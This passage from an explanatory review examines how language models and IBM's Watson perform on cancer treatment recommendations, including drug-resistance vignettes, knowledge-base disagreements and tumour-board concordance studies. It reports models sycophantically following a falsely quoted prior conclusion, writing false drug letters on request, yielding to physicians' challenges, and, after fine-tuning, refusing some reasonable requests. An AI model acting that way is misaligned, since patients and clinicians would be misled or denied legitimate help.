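The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but the weak models' ratings were misleading. On resistance cases, GPT-4o-mini was on average 42 points more confident when it wrongly endorsed a drug than when it correctly declined, and Qwen was 52 points more confident. Claude Opus 5 was 11.5 points less confident when it wrongly endorsed one. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a specialist would miss most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

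### When knowledge bases disagree

The apparent failure rate depends on which knowledge base supplies the correct answers. The researchers ran three OpenAI models on all five.

| Knowledge base | Resistance cases | Share at level D | GPT-4.1 endorsed | GPT-4o endorsed | GPT-4o-mini endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIViC | 312 | 46% | 35.3% | 54.2% | 72.4% |
| CKB | 998 | 87% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% |
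| CGI | 113 | 21% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| Molecular Oncology Almanac | 20 | 40% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| OncoKB | 21 | 76% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

The measured rate at which a model endorses drugs that should fail depends on the database used to test it. GPT-4.1 endorsed a third of these drugs when tested on CIViC and one in 21 when tested on OncoKB. Other models show the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 23.7% of CIViC's resistance cases and 6.2% of CGI's, and o4-mini did so in 21.8% and 1.8%.

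Part of the drop on CGI occurred because Claude Opus 5 endorsed CGI's drugs less often in general, not just when the tumour was resistant. It endorsed only 37% of CGI's sensitive cases, compared with 70% of CIViC's, possibly because nearly nine in ten of CGI's sensitive cases rest on early trials, case reports or laboratory work.

Strength of evidence matters for resistance as well. On CIViC's level B cases, which have clinical evidence, the gap between sensitive and resistance cases was 60 points for Claude Opus 5 and 44 for GPT-4o-mini. At level D, the gaps were 21 and 3 points. On CKB's cases at levels C and D, none of the three OpenAI models showed a measurable ability to tell the two apart. This doesn't prove that the models failed, because a cautious doctor might decline every drug whose only evidence comes from experiments on cells, whatever the results, and would also score 0.

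About 72% of the 1,464 resistance cases are at level D, and most of those come from CKB. Genomenon, which owns CKB, uses the label "resistant" when published work shows resistance through a biochemically supported mechanism, and an experiment on cells can show this. The benchmark is therefore less informative about patients than its size suggests.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou looked up CIViC's 312 resistance cases in OncoKB to find those that both groups of curators agree on. OncoKB had an assessment for 175 of them and confirmed resistance in 41. The other 134 do not necessarily contradict CIViC, because OncoKB may not list the resistance.

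The results on the 41 confirmed cases are much clearer. Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each endorsed one drug, and o4-mini endorsed none. GPT-4o endorsed 17, always with "consider". Qwen endorsed 39. Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 19 and strongly recommended 16 of them, the highest rate of strong recommendations in the group. However, its matched difference on the full CIViC set was in the middle of the range.

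Even zero mistakes in 41 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the cases involve only eight genes. The cases are also the best-established examples, so the results are weak evidence of performance on the obscure variants for which a tumour board might want help.

The disagreement between knowledge bases predates language models. In *A harmonized meta-knowledgebase of clinical interpretations of somatic genomic variants in cancer*, Wagner, Walsh and colleagues (2020) merged six knowledge bases and found that 77% of the 3,439 variants appeared in only one of them. Of the 4,354 publications that curators had cited, 83% appeared in a single knowledge base and one appeared in all six. In the Stanford data, CIViC lists 293 distinct pairings of a resistance variant and a drug, CKB lists 933, and 17 appear in both.

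Wagner and colleagues looked up one variant in all six databases. It duplicates four amino acids in HER2, the receptor encoded by the gene ERBB2, and papers write it in several ways, including M774insAYVM and A775_G776insYVMA. A search for one name can miss entries filed under another. Curators at two of the databases also reached opposite conclusions about neratinib, a drug that blocks HER2. OncoKB listed lung cancers with cancer-causing ERBB2 mutations as responding to it, based on clinical evidence, while CKB listed lung cancers with this variant as predicted to resist it. A model that endorsed neratinib for such a patient would be marked correct against OncoKB's entry and dangerously wrong against CKB's. These were the entries in 2020, and they may have changed since.

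Drug combinations cause a similar problem. For example, panitumumab alone fails in colorectal cancer with KRAS G12C. A model limited to four fixed answers could not specify that panitumumab is worth considering in combination with sotorasib, and answering "consider" would count against it.

### Models that report the resistance and endorse the drug

Ashrafi and Daneshjou separately asked the models whether the variant is associated with resistance to the drug, then compared the answers with the models' recommendations. The models answered "yes" for 63% to 89% of CIViC's 312 resistance cases.

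The stronger models' drug recommendations were mostly consistent with their answers about resistance. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in 10% of the cases in which it had reported resistance and in 59% of those in which it had answered "unknown". For GPT-5, the figures were 8% and 31% respectively. GPT-4o endorsed the drug more often after reporting resistance (61%) than after answering "unknown" (35%). GPT-4o-mini reported resistance in 276 cases, more than any other model, but still endorsed the drug in 78% of them.

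A tendency to say yes would explain GPT-4o-mini's answers more simply than knowledge that it failed to apply. The researchers asked about resistance only for drugs that the tumour resists, so "yes" was always the correct answer. A model that agrees with everything would confirm both the resistance and the drug when asked about each. Asking the same question about sensitive variants would show which explanation is right.

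### One false sentence

The researchers next repeated the vignette, told each model that it had earlier concluded that the variant confers resistance, and asked for a recommendation. In cases where a model really had reported resistance, endorsement fell to between 0% and 3.5% for all seven models in this experiment, including a drop from 78% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini.

This could mean that the models only needed a reminder. To check, the researchers reversed the quoted conclusion, so that the prompt falsely said the model had found no resistance. The table covers only cases in which each model had reported resistance.

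| Model | Endorsed, nothing quoted | Endorsed, own conclusion quoted | Endorsed, false conclusion quoted | "Strongly recommend", false conclusion quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 3.5% | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 0.4% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.6% | 2.1% | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6% | 2.4% | 77.0% | 66.5% |
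| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 0.9% | 95.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 47.8% |

Most of the models followed the quoted conclusion whether it was true or false. GPT-4.1 strongly recommended 6% of the drugs that the tumour resists when it saw no conclusion, and 56% when it saw one false sentence. Claude Opus 5 endorsed only slightly more of these drugs after seeing the false sentence, and the increase could be due to chance.

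The prompt also ended with an instruction that any departure from the earlier conclusion should reflect the evidence for the specific alteration, which might have made the models more careful. When the researchers tested this instruction alone, endorsement changed by less than one point on average. The true conclusion alone lowered endorsement by 35 points.

Some deference to a quoted earlier conclusion is reasonable, because each request started from scratch and the model had no record to check the quote against. A human consultant who reads "you concluded last week that this is safe" might also trust the note. But such notes can be wrong. If a program works in several steps and passes a summary of one step to the next, a mistake in the summary could carry through to the recommendation. A doctor might also misremember what the chatbot said the day before.

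The experiment can't show whether the models accepted the sentence because it was presented as their own, since Ashrafi and Daneshjou did not try attributing it to a colleague. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, ran a similar comparison on general exam questions. After seven models had answered correctly, they showed them an argument for a wrong option. On average the models abandoned the correct answer 49% of the time when the argument was anonymous and 56% when the prompt said the model had written it. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 23% and 30%. Self-attribution made the models switch more often, but most of the switching happened without it. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which used moral dilemmas, the effect of self-attribution came from the word "your" and was much weaker in newer models. If cancer questions work the same way, a false claim from a colleague would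 probably sway a model nearly as much as a false claim about its own past answer.

### Agreeableness in drug advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *When helpfulness backfires* with requests that make no sense. For each of 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, they asked models for a letter telling people that one version had new side effects and that they should take the other instead. Since both names refer to the same drug, the letter would be false. The group had shown earlier that these models match brand and generic names almost perfectly.

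GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2023 or 2024, wrote the letter every time. Llama 3 8B wrote it in 47 of 50 cases, and Llama 3 70B refused in 21.

When the prompt gave permission to refuse and told the model to recall the facts about the drug first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. The answer also changed when the Stanford researchers quoted a model's own statement of resistance in the prompt. But in practice, somebody has to know in advance which fact to ask for, and a doctor who already suspected resistance would not need the reminder.

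Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of such requests paired with good refusals, then tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. The trained models also turned down some reasonable requests. Of 20 such requests, half of them based on real FDA safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. The researchers still describe the result as a successful balance between safety and usefulness. In cancer care, the equivalent would be a program that stops recommending imatinib for T315I but also sometimes declines to recommend ponatinib.

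The 100% figure doesn't apply to tumour boards, because writing a letter on request is different from judging a treatment. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a consultation. They gave five open models 500 medical questions along with a false claim from the user, and collected 1.2 million answers. The models gave in 2.5% of the time when the claim came with the question, and 7% of the time when the user challenged a correct answer afterwards.

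The models also changed correct answers more often when challenged by users who said they were physicians (9% of challenges) than by self-described laypeople (5.1%). Most users of tumour board software are physicians, so the model is most likely to change a correct answer when challenged by the people it is supposed to check. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b to 14% for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's answers. Supplying the verified answer in the prompt lowered the rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

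Newer and larger models seem better at refusing unsafe drug requests. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested AI agents that talk to patients. GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, to a patient with asthma. Claude Sonnet 5 refused oxycodone to a patient whose records showed treatment with buprenorphine. The weakest agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, failed about one in six safety cases. These results may not carry over to rare resistance variants, which ordinary textbooks usually don't cover as they do these drug dangers.

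### What remains when the model has the evidence

Ashrafi and Daneshjou also gave the models the curated statement that each case came from, as if a search had retrieved it. In resistance cases, this effectively gave the models the answer. All seven models in the main experiments improved, as did GPT-5.

| Model | Endorsed without the evidence | Endorsed with it | "Strongly recommend" with it |
|---|---|---|---|
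| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 17.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 18.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 23.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-5's endorsement rate fell from 21.8% to 15.1%, a smaller improvement than any of these, and it still endorsed about 47 of the 312 drugs with the contrary evidence in the prompt. For the seven models in the table, most of the remaining endorsements were "consider", which may be fair if the supplied evidence was a single laboratory study. Strong recommendations fell to between 0.3% and 3.5%.

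Six of the seven models endorsed more of the suitable drugs once they had the evidence, so the improvement was not only due to greater caution. GPT-4o-mini's matched difference rose from 5 to 74, which suggests that much of its earlier failure came from missing or unused information.

Retrieving the wrong text can make recommendations worse. In another experiment, the researchers supplied a statement about a different variant of the same gene, one that makes a drug more likely to work, and Claude Haiku 4.5's endorsements of drugs that should fail rose from 44.6% to 52.6%. For a T315I patient, this would be like retrieving an article about imatinib's success in ordinary BCR::ABL1 leukaemia. Gemini's endorsements fell to 4.5% with the irrelevant statement, slightly lower than with the correct one, so almost any added text seems to have reduced its endorsements. Retrieval systems such as the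 one described by Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) in *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* must first find the right entry.

### How doctors would answer

How oncologists would score on these vignettes is unknown. Ashrafi and Daneshjou prepared 50 cases for clinicians to judge, but the judgments were not ready in time for the paper. Without them, it is hard to say whether endorsing 22% of the resistance cases is bad, since some of the answers counted as errors may be drugs that a specialist would also consider.

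For *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment, and asked two oncologists to label 50 of them as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking information. The oncologists agreed on 34 (kappa 0.55). Nearly all their disagreements were about whether the case contained enough information or whether a better drug existed. One oncologist rejected all 20 treatments that the benchmark lists as unsupported, and the other rejected 19. This suggests that doctors would probably agree to reject imatinib for T315I but disagree about many of the level D cases.

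The same study tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in mid-2026. They approved at most 2.2% of the unsupported treatments, a far better result than on resistance. The unsupported treatments were more obvious mistakes, such as a drug for a different mutation or one approved only for another cancer, and the prompts asked the models to audit a recommendation. Recommending imatinib for T315I is a harder mistake to spot because the drug does target the mutated protein.

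## How AI treatment recommendations compare with tumour boards

A tumour board chooses a treatment for a whole patient, which is harder than judging one drug against one variant. To test AI systems on this task, researchers give them cases that a board has discussed and measure concordance, the share of cases in which the system's recommendation agrees with the board's. They began in the 2010s with IBM's commercial program Watson for Oncology.

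### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next year IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering to train Watson to help treat cancer. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted treatments such as chemotherapy, surgery and radiotherapy into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

One or two doctors trained IBM's Watson program for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had made up. Andrew Norden, then a deputy health chief at IBM, wrote this in internal slides from mid-2017, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). IBM's executives told customers that the advice came from data on real patients. The doctors used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had used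 statistics to decide how many the program needed. The advice therefore reflected the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital, who sometimes departed from national guidelines.

Norden's example of a dangerous recommendation involved a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns of severe or fatal bleeding. Spotting this mistake requires no knowledge of genetics, and a rule against giving bevacizumab to bleeding patients would have prevented it.

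Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the lung cancer recommendation came up in system testing and that no real patient received it. Advisory Board (2018) reported this reply as covering all the unsafe examples, but in STAT's article it refers only to the lung cancer case. According to the slides, customers as well as IBM's own specialists found unsafe recommendations, so some may have come up in hospitals. The slides don't mention any harm to patients, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because IBM wrote them to assess the product, not to trace what happened to patients.

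The hospital also defended the invented cases, arguing that old patient records can teach a program outdated treatments because standards of care change quickly, and that invented cases can include options the hospital rarely used. This is reasonable, and the small number of doctors was probably a bigger problem than the use of invented cases. IBM pointed to 11 software updates in the previous year and told Gizmodo that 230 hospitals were using the program, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

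Watson was also hard to keep up to date. Mark Kris, who led its training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, called this "a struggle" in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. He said a single conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, while Watson's trainers had to add new literature and cases by hand.

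*What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that IBM shelved Watson for Oncology and, at the end of 2020, discontinued Watson for Genomics, a related product that searched papers for a patient's mutations. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already abandoned a separate Watson project after spending four years and $62 million on it. In 2022 IBM sold its health data and analytics business to an investment firm, which renamed it Merative, according to *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data, assets* (Becker's Hospital Review).

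### Why Watson's agreement rates were so high

While customers were complaining, hospitals in several countries published studies in which Watson's recommendations matched their doctors' most of the time. Most of the figures in the table come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, which collects earlier studies. The Chinese figure for bowel cancer comes from 250 patients in Shanghai (*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*). The figure for stomach cancer comes from 235 patients in Qingdao (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*).

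| Country | Breast | Lung | Bowel | Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% colon, 93% rectal | not given |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 91% | 54.5% |

These rates overstate agreement because researchers defined it broadly. Tian and colleagues counted a case as concordant if Watson had listed the board's treatment as either "recommended" or "for consideration". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), which pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients, also counted both categories. On this definition, a program that put every treatment under "for consideration" would score 100%. The drugs Watson recommended for the bleeding patient would also have counted as agreement in any case where the board chose them for someone who wasn't bleeding, so a high score is little evidence that the program recognises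 when a treatment is dangerous.

Second reviews can also raise the agreement rate. Tian and colleagues mention an earlier breast cancer study in which agreement rose from 77% to 93% after doctors took a second, blinded look at the cases where they had disagreed with Watson. The Indian figure for breast cancer probably came about this way. If doctors reconsider only the 23 disagreements in 100 cases, some will become agreements by chance or because guidelines have changed, but none of the 77 agreements can become disagreements because they aren't reviewed again.

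IBM was also involved in some of the research. The Thai study *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) lists IBM Watson Health among its five affiliations. Norden wrote in the 2017 slides that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He added that a rigorous study would be risky for a product already on sale.

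The low figure from Qingdao is misleading in the other direction. Of the 107 patients whose treatment Watson did not endorse, 55 had received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy combination common in China but not offered by Watson. If it had been, agreement would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%. The lack of a Chinese regimen in an American program is inconvenient but doesn't endanger anyone, yet in a concordance study it counts the same as the bevacizumab mistake.

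### The first language models

Researchers began running similar tests on language models in 2023. *Leveraging large language models for decision support in personalized oncology* (Benary, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Berlin experiment in which four models suggested treatments for ten fictional patients. Compared with a human expert's list of treatments, the models' suggestions had F1 scores of only 0.04 to 0.19, or 0.29 when combined. However, the models suggested two useful options that the expert had not listed.

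In the same year, Chen, Kann and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) how to treat breast, prostate and lung cancers. Nearly all of its 104 answers included at least one treatment that matched US guidelines, but about a third of those also included one that did not. ChatGPT would have scored almost perfectly if the study had only checked whether each answer included a correct treatment.

### Twenty real cases in Augsburg

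Schmutz and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4.0 on real patients rather than fictional ones. They took 20 consecutive cases that the molecular tumour board in Augsburg, Germany, had discussed between June and August 2021, just before the model's training data ended. They gave the model the board's summary of each case, without the patient's age or other illnesses, and asked for treatments, further tests and sources. They ran each case three times.

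ChatGPT proposed a median of three treatments per case, compared with one from the tumour board. The board ordered slightly more tests (a median of two, compared with one), though this difference could be due to chance. For one patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, the board recommended no treatment, while ChatGPT suggested several.

Two reviewers graded the evidence for each treatment. Most suggestions from both ChatGPT and the board had strong or moderate evidence. One reviewer put an average of 15% of ChatGPT's suggestions per case in the two weakest grades, and the other put 6% there. None of the board's suggestions fell in those grades. The weak suggestions clustered in three patients: the one with glioblastoma, one with oesophageal cancer and one whose doctors could not find the original tumour. These patients had many genetic changes and few approved targeted drugs,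 so ChatGPT had a lot to comment on and little good evidence to use.

The answers also varied from run to run. Schmutz and colleagues measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two sets of answers. The median was 0.51, and cases ranged from 0.12 to 1. In 18 of the 20 cases, a repeat run introduced a class of drug that an earlier run had not mentioned, so a doctor who asks only once may not see every class the model would suggest.

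To compare the quality of the lists, the researchers devised a score:

score = correct suggestions / (correct suggestions + wrong suggestions + 1)

ChatGPT's median score was 0.67, similar to the tumour board's, which was 0.75 from one reviewer and 0.67 from the other. But the score favours long lists. One correct suggestion with no wrong ones scores 0.5, whereas six correct suggestions with two wrong ones score 0.67, even though the first list might be much safer for a patient. The score also gives every wrong suggestion the same weight, whether it is a harmless extra or a drug that could kill the patient. Schmutz and colleagues recognise this and propose that future studies sort errors into three grades of severity.

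ChatGPT took a median of 15.2 minutes per case, including the time to prepare the prompt, and two oncologists took 34.7 minutes. The difference of 19.5 minutes does not account for the time needed to check the answer. If there were three treatments to check, spending more than six and a half minutes on each would erase the time saved, and reading even one cited paper properly can take longer than that.

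The researchers also retested four of the cases on newer versions. GPT-4o averaged 0.5 in August 2024, worse than the original model, and 0.88 in August 2025. The large increase may partly reflect longer lists, since seven correct suggestions and no wrong ones would score 0.88. A hospital can't rely on a single test of a model, because GPT-4o's behaviour changed greatly in a year under the same name.

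### The patient with nine mutations

In the rectal cancer case from Augsburg, ChatGPT cited a paper on cetuximab resistance to support using cetuximab. The model went wrong at an early step. It treated the mutations as separate targets, even though one of them probably explained most of the others.

That mutation was POLE P286R, which makes a tumour collect a very large number of mutations. If an ordinary tumour has 4 mutations per million DNA letters and a POLE tumour has 100, a small panel that reads 50,000 letters would find an average of 0.2 chance mutations in the first and 5 in the second. This patient had nine mutations on a small panel. Some of them, such as the two in PIK3CA, may help the cancer grow, but the ones in EGFR, ALK and JAK1 are probably passengers, which do not. ChatGPT proposed a drug for each of those three.

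| Mutation | Drug proposed | Paper cited in support |
|---|---|---|
| EGFR E758K | cetuximab or panitumumab | A study of an EGFR mutation that causes resistance to cetuximab |
| ALK F1193L | crizotinib | A review of resistance to ALK drugs |
| JAK1 T688P | ruxolitinib | A review of a group of blood cancers |

All three papers exist and are about the right gene. ChatGPT's answer did include the caveat that the EGFR mutation was not well studied. It also recommended staining the tumour for certain proteins and cited a guideline on hormone receptors in breast cancer.

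The drug list is more worrying because the patient had stage IIIC cancer, which had reached nearby lymph nodes but not distant organs. Doctors usually aim for a cure at this stage. The patient had already received chemotherapy to shrink the tumour, and the next step is normally surgery, often with radiotherapy. ChatGPT warned that targeted drugs are not standard at this stage, but its table of treatments did not mention surgery, possibly because the prompt had asked for specific drugs.

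ChatGPT's answer also included measuring the tumour mutation burden to see whether immunotherapy might help, which was close to the right idea. The tumour lacked the usual genetic marker for immunotherapy in bowel cancer, so the POLE mutation was the main clue. An expert would have recognised from that mutation that the burden was probably very high.

### Comparisons with working boards

In all the studies so far, researchers used old cases, whose answers might have been tidied up. Oncologists in India instead ran a prospective study, collecting cases as they arrived, with consecutive patients whom a national molecular tumour board discussed between July 2025 and January 2026. They gave each anonymised case twice to ChatGPT (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2), Gemini (2.5 Flash and 3 Pro), Perplexity and DeepSeek. The models were not given the board's decisions, and the reviewers did not know which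 model had written which answer.

The four systems agreed with the board in 88%, 83%, 74% and 55% of cases, though the published summary does not link these rates to named systems. The rates are high for such sick patients, about half of whom had already had at least three treatments. But agreement largely meant agreeing on which signalling pathway drove the cancer and how strong the evidence was. Doctors can agree that a tumour depends on the EGFR pathway and still disagree about which drug to use.

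The comparison also covered only 80 of the 108 cases, because the researchers excluded those in which the board had found no main pathway. This probably raised the scores, since the best answer in those cases may be that there is nothing to target, and a model that always finds a target would get them wrong. On the other hand, the main figures count unreadable or inconsistent answers as failures, and these made up 4% to 21% of output, depending on the system.

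Agreement was highest where the evidence was strong, as with human boards. Even with these recent models, 36% to 49% of the references were false in some way, depending on the system. If the errors were independent, a list of three references would be free of errors only about a quarter of the time at the 36% rate.

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a working tumour board in Mainz, Germany. The study ran two small open models from 2025, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital. The board discussed 17 patients with head and neck cancer as usual and saw the models' recommendations only after making its decision. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its mind only if a model's recommendation revealed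 something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

The board changed one decision, adding a further examination after Gemma pointed out an unexpected scan finding that nobody had followed up. Gemma had caught an omission in the paperwork, which had little to do with choosing a treatment. The models did worse on treatment. Gemma's first choice matched the board's for 6 of the 17 patients, and gpt-oss's matched for 7.

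The board's members also rated whether each answer contained information that could harm the patient if followed. They said it did in 25 of 93 ratings for Gemma (27%) and 14 of 83 for gpt-oss (17%). Each patient had about five or six raters, so the share of patients with a hazardous recommendation could be very different from the share of ratings. Gemma's 25 ratings, for example, could come from five patients on whom every rater agreed, or from all 17 patients with one or two doctors flagging a risk for each.

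The lower figure for gpt-oss may also be less reassuring because the model gave no clear recommendation for 7 of the 17 patients and asked for more tests, so it had fewer chances to recommend something harmful. For five patients, it required a PET-CT scan, which shows active tumour tissue across the body, before it would recommend a treatment. The board chose that scan as the next step for only one. An unnecessary scan exposes the patient to radiation and can delay treatment.

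Buhr and colleagues sorted the doctors' written comments about hazards into four types and counted the patients affected.

| Type of error | Example | Gemma | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Omitting treatment after surgery despite risk factors, or adding it without any | 4 | 4 |
| Misread case | Treating the removal of a tissue sample as an operation to remove the tumour | 3 | 1 |
| Faulty reasoning | Basing radiotherapy on the surgical margins alone when the tumour's stage already called for it | 2 | 1 |
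| Confused wording | Mixing up treatment before and after surgery | 0 | 1 |

Misreading the case is perhaps the most dangerous of these errors because the rest of the answer can follow sensibly from the mistake. If the model wrongly records that a surgeon has removed the tumour, it will recommend treatment meant for any cancer cells left after surgery. The models also sometimes missed earlier radiotherapy that was clearly documented, and giving a full dose to the same area again can cause serious damage.

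The Mainz models were small, and neither could look up the guidelines it was prompted to follow. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study included 17 patients, too few to estimate precisely how often each mistake occurs.

### Sarcoma and average scores

Sarcomas are rare cancers of soft tissue and bone, and treatment often depends on giving chemotherapy, radiotherapy and surgery in the right order. Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, gave ChatGPT-4o the referral letters of 138 patients whom a tumour board in Tübingen had discussed in 2024. Two sarcoma specialists used five criteria to compare the model's answers with the board's decisions.

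The median score was 0.857 out of 1, but the order or timing of treatment was wrong for 32 patients (23%), and the chemotherapy was wrong for 18 of the 64 patients scored on it (28%). The median can be high despite such errors because a model that gets everything right except the chemotherapy still scores 0.8. In 16 cases (12%), the type of treatment was inappropriate or contradicted guidelines.

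The specialists found invented facts in only four answers. In one, ChatGPT assumed that the patient had already had surgery and so recommended radiotherapy at the wrong time. Most of its mistakes were therefore bad judgments about correctly read cases, and software that checks answers only for invented facts would miss them. The researchers entered all 138 patients in a single long chat, a flaw that may have made the results worse because details from earlier patients could have influenced later answers.

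### Survival when treatment matches the software

Agreement with a tumour board is a proxy for what patients care about: whether they live longer or better. Two studies compared survival between patients whose treatment matched the software's recommendation and patients whose treatment did not. In both, doctors chose treatments without seeing the software's recommendations, and researchers later checked whether they matched.

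In the Qingdao study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for other patients. After adjustment for cancer stage and a few other factors, the matched patients died at about 37% of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.374). The abstract gives a more favourable hazard ratio of 0.312, but the results table shows that this figure is unadjusted.

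An effect this large should make us suspicious. Many of the unmatched patients had received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as about as effective as other standard treatment. If so, missing out on Watson's advice can't have harmed those patients much. The two groups also differed from the start. Stage I or II cancer was more common among the matched patients (21% against 8%), and adjusting for four broad stages doesn't remove differences within each stage. Six of the unmatched patients took apatinib, which doctors use after other treatments have failed. These patients probably had few options left before anyone consulted Watson.

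In the other, much larger study, *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a Korean registry of 13,614 patients with the most common type of liver cancer, diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to choose one treatment for each patient, following the guidelines in force at the time of diagnosis. The models' choices matched the doctors' in 31%, 33% and 27% of cases, respectively.

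The link between survival and receiving the treatment the model chose reversed between early and advanced disease. The table shows the adjusted hazard ratios for patients who received that treatment. A ratio below 1 means they died at a lower rate than patients who did not.

| Model | Early stage | Advanced stage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.74 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.85 | 1.48 |

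The results more likely reflect doctors paying closer attention than the models to how well the patient's liver was working than a reason to follow ChatGPT for early liver cancer and do the opposite for advanced cancer. Surgery can cure early liver cancer, but a patient with a failing liver may not survive the operation. ChatGPT recommended surgery for 843 early-stage patients whose doctors had chosen a gentler procedure that blocks the tumour's blood supply. Early-stage patients whose treatment did not match the recommendation had worse blood test results for liver function.

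In an invented example, a program recommends surgery for all 100 patients with early cancer. Fifty have strong livers, and 80% of them live for five years. The other fifty have weak livers, and 40% live that long. If doctors operate only on the first fifty, five-year survival is 80% where treatment matched the program and 40% where it did not. Following the program would appear to double the chance of survival, although it gave everyone the same advice and ignored the condition of their livers, which mattered most.

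In advanced disease, the bias is in the opposite direction. The models often recommended drugs or supportive care alone, and doctors mostly chose the same for the sickest patients. Among patients with advanced disease, the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice, compared with 24% of the others. The matched patients would probably have died sooner than the others whatever their doctors did.

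Yang and colleagues tried to correct for such differences in several ways, and the pattern persisted. But they could adjust only for what the registry recorded, and it had no scans showing where the tumour was or whether a surgeon could reach it. Another reason for doubt is that, among patients who received the same treatment, those whose treatment matched the model's advice did not consistently live longer.

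The low agreement also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers uploaded the patients' data as a spreadsheet and told the models to fill in a column with one treatment for each patient. A model might well have written a few general rules and applied them to every row, which would explain why it overlooked individual circumstances. A newer single-hospital study, *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, reports substantial agreement between language models and a board on 100 patients with liver or bile duct cancer, but also marked differences between models.

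### How far agreement can be trusted

Boards disagree with each other, as the Dutch, German and Japanese comparisons showed, so agreement with any one of them has a ceiling. Imagine a choice between two treatments, only one of which is right, and a board that picks the right one 80% of the time. A perfect model would agree with this board in 80% of cases. A model that is also right 80% of the time but makes its mistakes independently would agree in

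0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of cases. A model that had learned to copy the board, including all its mistakes, would agree every time. Ranking the three by agreement would put the copy first and the perfect model second. This matters for any program that a hospital trains on its own past decisions.

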